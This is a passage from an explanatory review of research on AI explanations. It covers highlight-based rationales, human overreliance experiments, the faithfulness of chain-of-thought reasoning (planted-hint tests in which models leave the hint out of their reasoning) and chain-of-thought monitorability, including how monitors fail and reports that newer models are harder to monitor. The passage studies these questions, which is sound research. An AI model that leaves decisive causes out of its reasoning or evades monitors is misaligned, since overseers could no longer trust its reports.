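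To see whether this was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess the decisions of three such systems from the pattern of highlighting, without the words.

| Texts | Random guessing | Accuracy from the pattern alone |
|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | 50% | 54–69% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 50% | 52–63% |
| Reviews of electronics | 50% | 58–61% |
| News articles in four categories | 25% | 35–42% |
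| Medical trial reports | 33% | 33–39% |
| Online discussions in 20 categories | 5% | 9–11% |

They also tried guessing from counts of commas, dashes, capital letters and similar features. On the news articles, these guesses were 41 percent accurate when the counts came from the full text and 43 to 48 percent accurate when they came from the highlighted words, so selecting the words had made the counts slightly more informative.

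Jacovi and Goldberg say that this does not prove the predictors used the patterns. The patterns could also be a side effect of accurate selection. If unhappy customers tend to complain at the end of a review, a selector that accurately marks complaints will leave a pattern that reveals the answer. An evaluator could test whether the predictor uses this pattern by keeping the positions and replacing the marked words with neutral ones. If the predictor still gave its original answers, it would be using the pattern.

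The other failure is the *dominant selector*, which in effect makes the decision itself and passes on words that lead the predictor to the same answer. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a film reviewer calls a history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and changing the word to "Hawaii" would change the verdict. But its designers trained it to select the kind of words people mark as evidence, and people avoid giving a country as a reason, so it passes on "disappointed" instead. Because the selector passes on that word mainly when it has already chosen "negative", the predictor learns to answer "negative" when it sees the word.

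The same could happen with the heart disease record. A selector could respond to the patient's age and pass on only "non-anginal chest pain". The doctor would know that the predictor saw only those words, but would still be wrong about why the model gave its answer.

### Deciding first and checking the highlight afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, which they call predict-select-verify:

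1. The predictor reads the whole text and gives its answer, *ŷ* = *m*ₚ(*x*).
2. The selector chooses some words as evidence.
3. The system runs the predictor on those words alone and accepts the highlight only if the answer is again *ŷ*.

The selector can no longer influence the decision, because the predictor has already made it. So a reader who takes the highlight as evidence chosen afterwards is right. The model also loses no accuracy by producing explanations, whereas the older select-predict systems made 13 to 22 percent more errors on full film reviews than comparable models that read the whole text.

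This solves only part of the problem. A predictor that reads the full review could rely on "Iran", but if "disappointed" alone also produces "negative", that highlight passes the check and the reader never learns about the country. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the highlight need not cover all the evidence the predictor used. It shows only that certain words were enough for the answer. Many readers will assume it shows more, so the screen should display a note explaining this limit.

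Jacovi and Goldberg also suggest letting the reader ask why the model gave its answer instead of the one they expected. The reader marks words that seem to support the expected answer, and the system looks for the smallest addition that brings back the model's actual answer. In one automatic version, a model had labelled a business article about a flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology. It gave the correct label from the body of the article alone, but adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to change the label. Knowing this would help somebody debug the model. Jacovi and Goldberg demonstrated the method on selected examples and did not test it with readers.

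### The parts of the story that readers supply

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument beyond highlights. It argues that people understand behaviour in terms of what an actor believed, what led to that belief, and what outside events affected the result. When an explanation omits one of these, readers may guess it from how a person would behave.

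Their example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera made it mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign, and at the higher speed a hidden bump threw it off the road. People who hear only that the car was driving at 50 in a 20 zone could easily imagine an impatient driver. Once they also hear about the debris, they will expect the car to slow down when the camera is clean.

Explanations by language models contain plenty of material for such guesses. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) examined 137 explanations by GPT-4, and at least two of the three raters found illustrative material, such as examples, in 86 of them. The paper illustrates this with an answer that explains 12 ÷ 4 by sharing a pizza cut into 12 pieces among four people. The pizza may help a child understand division, but readers should not conclude that the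 model used it to calculate the answer.

Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the picture of the model it gives the reader stays free of contradictions as the reader sees more of the model's behaviour. They consider faithfulness helpful for this but not strictly necessary. The standard is practical because it can be tested, but the result depends on how hard anyone looks for a contradiction. For example, the explanation that wrongly gave cholesterol instead of age as the reason would count as successful until someone looked at patients whose cholesterol was not typical for their age.

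Evaluators can also test for specific misreadings. After showing a doctor the highlighted record, they might ask whether she thinks the model used anything outside the highlight, whether it selected those words before or after producing its answer, and whether the words alone would have led to the same answer. Each question has a correct answer that depends on how the system works. A doctor who gets them wrong has misunderstood the explanation, even if she says it was clear.

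### Misjudging which steps mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning text influenced later ones. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 write out their reasoning on 15 easy school mathematics problems. To find out whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again with randomness switched off. Another language model scored how similar the old and new versions were in meaning, from 0 to 10. They counted scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and discarded the rest.

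The 80 participants all had a university degree and spoke English as their first language. Each answered the same 50 questions. For each question, they read the reasoning up to a target sentence and had to pick the only one of four marked earlier sentences that would change the target if removed. As a hint, they saw how the changed sentence would begin.

Participants chose the correct sentence 29 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent. The best participant scored 48 percent. Technical education, familiarity with reasoning texts and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. On half of the questions, at least 50 percent of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40 percent of the time.

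People's average score combines very different results for the two models: 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's texts, well above chance, and 20.9 percent on Qwen-3's, below chance. Only about 25 of the 50 questions came from each model, so a few unusual ones could account for part of the gap.

One question shows why the task was difficult. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The obvious choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model starts the next sentence with the question of what to find first.

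Levy and colleagues see a fundamental gap between how people interpret reasoning text and how models use it, but the example supports a more limited conclusion. Deleting the remark changed what the model wrote next, but probably not which facts it used or its final answer. Deleting the restated problem changed nothing, perhaps because the model could still read the distance in the original problem. A participant could have understood that the calculation depended on the 60 metres and still have been marked wrong.

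The use of easy problems may matter too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much individual steps change a model's chances of answering correctly. Responses to easy, well-known problems were less likely to contain a step that made a lasting difference, while responses to hard competition problems nearly always contained one. People might be better at spotting influential steps on hard problems, where more depends on those steps. Until someone tests that, a reader's impression of which step was decisive is a guess that should be checked by deleting the step.

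### What a preference for clear explanations tells us

Readers can have strong opinions about an explanation even when no one has tested what they learned from it. In Naveed and colleagues' fake-review experiment, each of the 166 participants compared a written explanation with word highlights for six product reviews. The two explanations appeared next to the review, and participants had to spend at least two minutes on each comparison. Scores ranged from +2 (the written explanation was much better) to −2 (the highlights were much better), with 0 meaning the two were about the same.

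| What participants compared | Average score |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Lower mental effort | 0.83 |

The preference is large and consistent, but the first five rows are nearly one result. Satisfaction correlated with understandability at 0.99, and trust correlated with help with the decision at 0.96. Participants seem to have formed an overall impression and repeated it for each question, which Naveed and colleagues recognise as a halo effect.

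The score for help with the decision records whether people felt helped, but nobody measured whether they became better at spotting fake reviews. ChatGPT classified every review in the experiment correctly, so participants could get every answer right just by believing the written explanation. The instructions asked ChatGPT for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", and it is hard to know what it would have written for a review it had misjudged.

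The experiment also can't show which format describes a given model better, because ChatGPT wrote the explanations for its own classifications, while the highlights came from a different classifier. The result is still good evidence that shoppers prefer sentences to highlights for this task, which is a reasonable starting point for a designer.

### Satisfaction, trust and performance

Evaluators should measure at least four things separately. *Satisfaction* is how much people like an explanation, and *trust* is how far they say they would depend on the model. Questionnaires measure both. *Reliance* is how often people follow the model's advice, and *performance* is how often their final decisions are right. Sun separates reported from observed reliance, and describes *overreliance* as accepting incorrect output or letting the AI make a decision it should not make.

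These measures don't always change together. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which features of the task changed how much people relied on the AI but not how much they said they trusted it. It also cites experiments in which people overrelied less when they were made to think for themselves, but liked the experience less. A company that picks its interface by customer satisfaction could therefore reject the one that prevents the most mistakes.

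Better understanding may not change people's decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Martens and colleagues (2025), who used a language model to turn numerical feature scores into short stories. An objective test showed that people understood the AI's reasoning much better from the stories, but they were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions. That may be fine if the AI's advice was usually good, or if people had sound reasons of their own.

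### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose doctors make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI that is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. Adding an explanation raises the share of right advice they accept from 85 to 95 percent, and the share of wrong advice they accept from 50 to 85 percent.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
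| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 10 | 3 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 79 |
| AI errors caught | 50% | 15% |

Accuracy rises from 78 to 79 percent, which would look like a small success if a study reported nothing else. But the doctors now accept 17 of the AI's errors, up from 10. If those errors are missed heart disease, seven more patients go home falsely reassured. The doctors also follow the AI in 93 cases, up from 78, which a company might present as a gain in trust. In both conditions, they do slightly worse than the AI would have done alone.

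The same calculation works for any AI whose advice is a yes or a no. Let *p* be the share of cases in which it is right, *a* the share of right advice that people accept, and *w* the share of wrong advice that they accept:

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

change in accuracy = *p* × (change in *a*) − (1 − *p*) × (change in *w*)

In the example, the explanation changes accuracy by 0.80 × 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.01, or one percentage point. If the doctors behave the same way, the explanation improves accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 78 percent of the time. Suppose the hospital starts using the system for a new group of patients, and the AI is right in only 70 percent of cases. The explanation would then lower accuracy from 74.5 percent to 71 percent, even though neither the explanation nor the doctors' behaviour had changed.

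Evaluators should therefore report how often people accept correct advice separately from how often they accept wrong advice. This takes planning, because a person who sees 20 cases from an AI that is right 80 percent of the time will see only about four errors. Researchers can include more errors than usual, but participants may notice and become warier than they would be at work.

### Experiments before 2025

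Early experiments mostly used conventional classifiers with highlights or short reasons. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase that advantage. In the same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", such as requiring people to decide before they saw the AI's answer. It reduced overreliance, but people rated it less favourably than some other interventions.

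Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found more encouraging results in 2023, using mazes. An explanation reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so people won't check an explanation if doing so takes as much work as solving the original problem.

### More reliance on right and wrong predictions alike

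In one of the larger experiments with a language model, Marusich and colleagues gave 320 participants facts about a person and asked them to predict either whether that person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone also saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters of the participants read an explanation with it, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After some practice, each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

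GPT-4o was right on roughly 67 to 69 percent of the student cases and 72 to 76 percent of the income cases. The explanations did not detectably change the accuracy of people's decisions (*p* = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the AI (*p* = 0.03). People relied on the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

For example, if the AI is right 70 percent of the time and people accept five percentage points more of both its right and its wrong advice, the formula gives an accuracy gain of 0.70 × 5 − 0.30 × 5 = 2 percentage points. An experiment could easily miss a gain this small, and the gain would come from people agreeing more often with a fairly good adviser, not from better judgment.

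Accuracy did not fall as the explanations became more persuasive, contrary to what Marusich and colleagues had expected. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Immediate feedback may have limited the damage, since participants quickly saw confident explanations turn out to be wrong. Doctors may not learn for months, if ever, that a diagnosis was wrong.

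### Explanations that raised confidence

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing picture in a pattern. They answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a paragraph or a map of influential areas of the image.

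| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but barely changed their confidence. The explanation made them more confident, with almost no change in accuracy. Comparing only the first column with the last would have wrongly attributed the answer's gain in accuracy to the explanation.

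A second experiment gave ten puzzles each to 100 other people, in groups of 20. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. People who saw paragraphs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the AI's answer 84 percent of the time when it was right, but found the correct answer only 16 percent of the time when it was wrong. A different group, who saw the probability the AI gave to each option, followed right answers less often (76 percent) but corrected 38 percent of the wrong ones. The differences between groups did not quite reach statistical significance (*p* = 0.055 for corrections), so they are better grounds for a larger experiment than for action.

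### Persuaded by explanations of wrong answers

A language model can argue fluently for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues (both 2026) in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. Ajwani and colleagues (2025) call this "adversarial helpfulness". The explanation makes the answer seem sensible, as the user asked, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

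Marusich and colleagues cite earlier evidence that adversarial explanations, which are designed to mislead, can be more persuasive than accurate ones. They also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people given explanations tend to overestimate how accurate language models are.

Readers are more alert to some kinds of error than to others. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier research which found that people were largely sensitive to whether a model's responses were consistent, and less sensitive to whether they were correct. The doctor may be suspicious of an explanation that contradicts itself, but the chest pain explanation is consistent.

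Expertise probably helps people spot flawed explanations, but a study can easily test the wrong people. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical terms may convince a layperson, while a doctor would see that the reasoning is flawed. Levy, Naveed and Marusich all recruited participants through the same online platform. A hospital can use their results to identify what to worry about, but not to estimate how often its own doctors would be fooled.

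### When explanations helped

The third experiment by Cohen and colleagues showed the clearest benefit in these studies. They split 80 people into groups of 20 and gave each person ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, which asks readers to analyse short arguments. The AI was again right on six of the ten.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
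|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People given ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which scored 60 percent. A useful explanation should improve both, and a general increase in trust could not have done so.

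The groups were small, and the paper reports identical test statistics for corrections and overall accuracy. One of the two may be a copying error, so the evidence that people corrected more mistakes is weaker than the evidence that they scored higher. Even here, they left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the different results to the task. A likely reason is that a reader can check an explanation of a written argument against the argument itself, for example by looking for an assumption that the explanation says the author makes. A paragraph about shapes and rotations is harder to compare with a picture. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, readers had almost nothing to check the explanations against. They could confirm that a student studied little, but not that this outweighed everything else about him.

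This is still a hypothesis. The puzzle and LSAT experiments also used different language models, and ChatGPT-5 may have written better explanations. But other results are consistent with the hypothesis. In the maze experiments, explanations helped when they made checking easier. *Is That Clear?* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on language models' answers, while sources made it easier for them to reject incorrect ones. A source lets the reader check the model's claim against something outside the model. The same paper cites evidence that questions designed to make users reason about a model's answer can help them recognise flawed claims.

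Information about uncertainty may help for a different reason. A doctor can use it to decide which verdicts to check, even if it doesn't show her what might be wrong with them. In an earlier experiment by Marusich and colleagues (2024), it improved people's decisions compared with a prediction alone. But in the LSAT results, people who saw probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer.

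Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest going further in medicine by having the model present evidence for and against several diagnoses without choosing one. The doctor would have no verdict to accept. One-sided or invented evidence could still mislead her, so the proposal needs the same kind of test.

### Running the test with doctors

To test the chest pain explanation, an evaluator could randomly assign doctors to four groups. The first would see only the records, the second would also see the model's answer, and the third would see the records, the answer and the model's explanation. The fourth would see the records and the answer with a different model's explanation of that answer, the same control that Mayne and colleagues used with machine predictors.

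The records should include enough wrong answers from the model to measure how many the doctors catch, including some for which it gives a plausible reason. The evaluator should record each doctor's decision before and after the advice, and count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. She should also ask each doctor what they expect the model to answer for the same man at 65. A doctor who overrules a wrong "no" but expects another "no" at 65 has made a good decision about this patient without learning that the model's answer depends on age.

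## Judging a model's reasoning text and its explanations of itself

A language model's chain of thought can affect its answer, because the model produces each word by processing all the words before it, including those it has just written. This is some reason to treat the chain of thought as a record of the model's computation. But the computation happens in the activations, and the text may not describe it. Readers easily overlook this because the model writes in ordinary sentences, often with "I" and "because", so its reasoning looks like a message from somebody who remembers making the decision.

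Researchers often treat a model's reasoning text as if it showed how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented the text as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and in autonomous systems such as self-driving cars (17 of 27).

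### Three texts about one answer

Suppose the heart disease model reasons in writing and then answers "no". The software shows the doctor a shortened version of the reasoning, and she asks the model why it answered "no". The full reasoning, the shortened version and the model's reply to her may read almost alike, but they need different tests.

| Text | Relation to the answer | What it should achieve | How to test it |
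|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The model writes it first and can draw on it when answering | Mention whatever changed the answer, and contribute to the answer itself | Change the record or plant a hint; remove or alter the text |
| Summary for users | The provider shortens or filters the reasoning text | Keep what the reader needs, including doubts | Compare it with the full text; ask readers what they conclude from it |
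| Explanation after the answer | The model writes it when the answer already exists | Tell the reader what the answer depends on | Check predictions about changed records |

A summary can mislead even when the reasoning text is good. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that summarising may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. The model might write, "The pain is non-anginal. At 65 I would worry, but he is under 50, so probably no." If the summary keeps only the remark about the pain, the doctor never learns that the model also mentioned age. Someone who tested only the full text would miss this omission.

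An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, so deleting the explanation to see whether the answer changes is not a useful test. The explanation may still be accurate, but the model has to reconstruct its reasons. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the network, one route estimated the sum while others worked on the digits. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation is useful for teaching addition, but it describes the network's own method poorly.

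### The planted-hint test

Evaluators usually don't know what caused a model's answer, which makes it hard to say whether a reasoning text has left the cause out. The planted-hint test gets round this by introducing a cause deliberately. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, carry it out like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
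2. Pick one of the other options at random, say C, and add a hint, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Ask again, and keep the question only if the model now answers C.
4. Check whether the new reasoning text presents the hint as something that affected the answer.
5. Report the share of the kept questions on which it does.

If the model's answers are stable across runs, the hint probably caused the change, because it is the only difference between the two prompts. A passing mention is not enough in step 4, because the professor's view may appear in the text only as agreeing with a conclusion already reached.

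Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on new questions even when it was wrong, and gave detailed reasons for it without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent.

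Those models wrote chains of thought because the prompt told them to. Later "reasoning models" learned in training to write long ones, and it seemed possible that these would disclose more of what affected the models' answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer only about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Developers have since replaced both models, so these figures can't be used to estimate the rates for current ones.

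### Whether chain of thought counts as explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude from such results that a chain of thought is not enough to interpret a model without further checks. They also give evidence that does not depend on hints. In one example, a model wrongly calculates the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle as 16, then a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give a different answer from the model's, so the model must have done some of the work outside the text.

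They use "faithful" more strictly than most researchers, because they also require the reasoning to be correct. By that definition, an honest account of a bad decision would be unfaithful. They also require that the conclusion depend on the stated reasons and that the text disclose all the relevant causes, which is closer to the usual meaning. They do not expect the text to match the internal computation step for step.

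Zaman and Srivastava reply that a planted-hint test measures only whether the text mentions one factor. A short text must omit most of what happens in a network, so a text that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false. They first repeated the test on three small models with three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's formatting data, and black squares marking the suggested option. For every combination of model and hint, at least 80 percent of the reasoning texts did not mention the hint. They then examined those texts in three other ways.

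They began with two tests of whether the reasoning mattered to the answer. One replaces the whole text with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. In many settings, more than 20 percent of the failed texts passed this test, and in the best setting 60 percent did. The other test adjusts the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For one Llama model, at least half of the texts that could be tested this way contained a step that mattered.

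The second approach measures how much of the hint's effect passes through the reasoning text. Let *x* be the question, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, *c* the original reasoning, *c*ₕ the reasoning written under the hint, and *p* the probability the model gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over the questions,

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

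Suppose the model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when both the question and the reasoning come from the run without the hint, 0.30 when only the question contains the hint, and 0.45 when only the reasoning comes from the hinted run. The direct effect of the hint is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. In the small models, the professor hint had an indirect effect reliably different from zero on every dataset, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

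So the text often contributed to the decision instead of just being added afterwards. But this result doesn't help the reader much, because a hint can steer the reasoning towards C, and the reasoning can then lead the model to answer C, without the text revealing the hint's role. A doctor who reads it will examine the argument but won't know to ask about the professor.

For their third approach, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 reasoning texts per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would mention the hint. If *n* attempts switched to the hinted answer and *m* of those mentioned the hint, then for one question

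faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With the formatting and black-square hints, more attempts barely helped the small models.

Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that the texts were incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is their weakest argument, because the measure cannot fall as *k* grows. If 3 of 20 attempts mention the hint, the measure is 0.15 for one attempt and 0.60 for five, though no single text has become more complete. The flat results for the other hints could mean that mentions were very rare. Also, a doctor normally reads only one text rather than 16.

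The scoring adds to the doubt. A language model judged which texts mentioned the hint, but only 36 percent of the texts it marked actually did, and it found only 31 percent of the true mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their first two tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, and the findings held. That check does not cover faithful@*k*, where one false alarm in 16 attempts counts as a success.

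The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that a text can give useful insight without matching the computation step for step. They still disagree about omissions, because Barez and colleagues count a text as faithful only if it discloses every relevant cause. Zaman and Srivastava are right that one omission doesn't make the rest of a text false. But an explanation can safely omit only what would not affect the reader's decision, and without the planted hint, the model would have answered differently. "Incompleteness" is an accurate term for this omission, but using it doesn't make the text safer to rely on.

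### Text that continues after the answer is settled

A model may also keep writing as if it were undecided when its answer is already predictable. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B for this by stopping their reasoning at many points and finding the likely answer in three ways. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's activations. They also made the model answer immediately, and had another language model identify which answer, if any, the text so far had reached.

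On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80 percent on the recall questions and up to 30 percent on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

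"Theater" is a strong word for this, because an early answer may be provisional and the later text may be a check that usually confirms it, as when people verify a sum they have already guessed. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so some expressions of doubt do correspond to changes inside the model. But when a record is easy for the heart disease model, three paragraphs of apparent weighing up may have had no effect on its answer, and the doctor can't tell this from the prose. Levy and colleagues found that people are poor at judging which sentences in a reasoning text influenced the rest.

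Boppana and colleagues explain the mismatch in Grice's terms. Readers expect a chain of thought to come from a cooperative speaker, who would state a conclusion once it was clear. But training has rewarded these models mainly for right answers, so we have little reason to expect them to write that way.

### What monitorability measures

People often don't need a full account of a model's computation. A company that runs a model on thousands of tasks may only want to know whether the model is cheating on any of them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. The property may be misconduct, such as deception, or something harmless, such as using a certain hint.

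This definition does not require the text to be faithful throughout. If an inspector wants to know whether the heart disease model relies on a hospital code, one mention of the code in the reasoning may be enough, even if the text misdescribes how the model weighs age. According to Li and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2025, arguing that monitorability, rather than faithfulness, is the key property for monitoring a model while it runs.

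OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types:

- **Intervention:** change something in the model's situation and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed. The planted-hint test belongs here.
- **Process:** choose a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
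- **Outcome property:** choose something that can be checked independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and see whether the monitor can predict it.

The charts use a score called G-mean², which multiplies two rates: the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the share of cases without the property that it clears. A monitor that flags 80 percent of the first group and clears 90 percent of the second scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none of the second group.

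In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the reasoning text than with only the model's actions and final output. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Monitorability was generally good, but it was very low on a task about flattering the user. OpenAI also asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. This helped, but less when the monitor saw only the reply and not the reasoning behind it. That is a warning for anyone who relies on explanations written after the answer, because the reply contained less of what the monitor needed than the reasoning did.

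### Legibility, coverage and uplift

A monitor can fail because it cannot follow the text, because the text leaves out what matters, or because the text adds nothing to what the model's actions already show. Separate measures help distinguish these failures.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend scoring the *legibility* of reasoning text from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model assigns the scores after researchers have calibrated it against people's ratings. "The pain is non-anginal, so no" would score 4 even if the pain had nothing to do with the answer.

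*Coverage* is how completely the text gives the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Another 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain of Thought Monitorability*, proposed scoring it together with legibility. The sentence about non-anginal pain has low coverage if the answer also depends on age and blood pressure. High coverage doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a text could contain a complete and valid medical argument for "no" while the model took its answer from the hospital code.

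*Uplift* is the improvement in detection that comes from reading the reasoning. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful actions when it sees only the actions, and 85 when it also reads the reasoning, the uplift is 25 percentage points. A simulatability test makes a similar comparison between results with and without an explanation. Evaluators should also check that reading the reasoning has not increased false alarms.

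### Why one kind of evidence cannot stand in for the other

Li and colleagues argue that we can't infer faithfulness from success at monitoring, or monitorability from evidence of faithfulness. They illustrate each point with an experiment.

In one study, DeepSeek-14B analysed code for security flaws. A probe could detect from the activations whether the reasoning contained a step that identified a flaw. Removing the pattern for such a step from the activations changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing randomly chosen patterns changed it in 5 to 11. Three language models then judged the quality of each analysis, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a correct reference answer. Their combined label was exactly right 42 percent of the time, less than the 53 percent they would have scored by always choosing the most common label. Across analyses by this model and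 two others, the judges labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two people given the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was at least partly feasible.

In the other experiment, the prompt included a claim that an expert favoured a wrong answer. A monitor that was also given the correct answer identified whether the model had followed the expert in all 22 test cases. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the experiment didn't show that the reasoning text helped. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the expert's influence inside the network failed, and it remained unknown whether the reasoning was faithful.

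The security experiment is an imperfect example of a faithful text that a monitor cannot use. The evidence from the activations is only suggestive (*p* = 0.051 for the changed verdicts), and judging whether a security analysis is correct is harder than noticing that a model is cheating. Whatever this experiment shows, a monitor may be too weak to understand a true account, or may do well by using clues unrelated to the account. Li and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they tested or assumed each link from the model to its reasoning, its answer and the monitor's verdict.

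### What developers reported in 2026

In December 2025, OpenAI found that more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful outputs, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale it was then using. It based this finding on two training runs and warned that larger runs might differ. But in the September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted by Davies and Bearman, OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra could also complete a much wider range of tasks without any chain of thought.

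The decrease means that monitors predicted the chosen properties less well from Astra's output. It does not show that Astra's reasoning text is mostly false or that the model misbehaves more. One possible reason is that a model that can do more work in its activations doesn't have to write as much of it down. OpenAI also reported that Astra showed lower faithfulness than an earlier model in some scenarios and a substantially greater ability to control what appears in its reasoning text. Davies and Bearman stress that having this ability is different from using it to hide something.

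Reports from other developers are mixed. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it still found the model's reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic raised concerns about the monitorability of its most powerful models, the Mythos models. Its recent reports also show some unfaithful reasoning in every model, though more powerful models tend to reason more faithfully.

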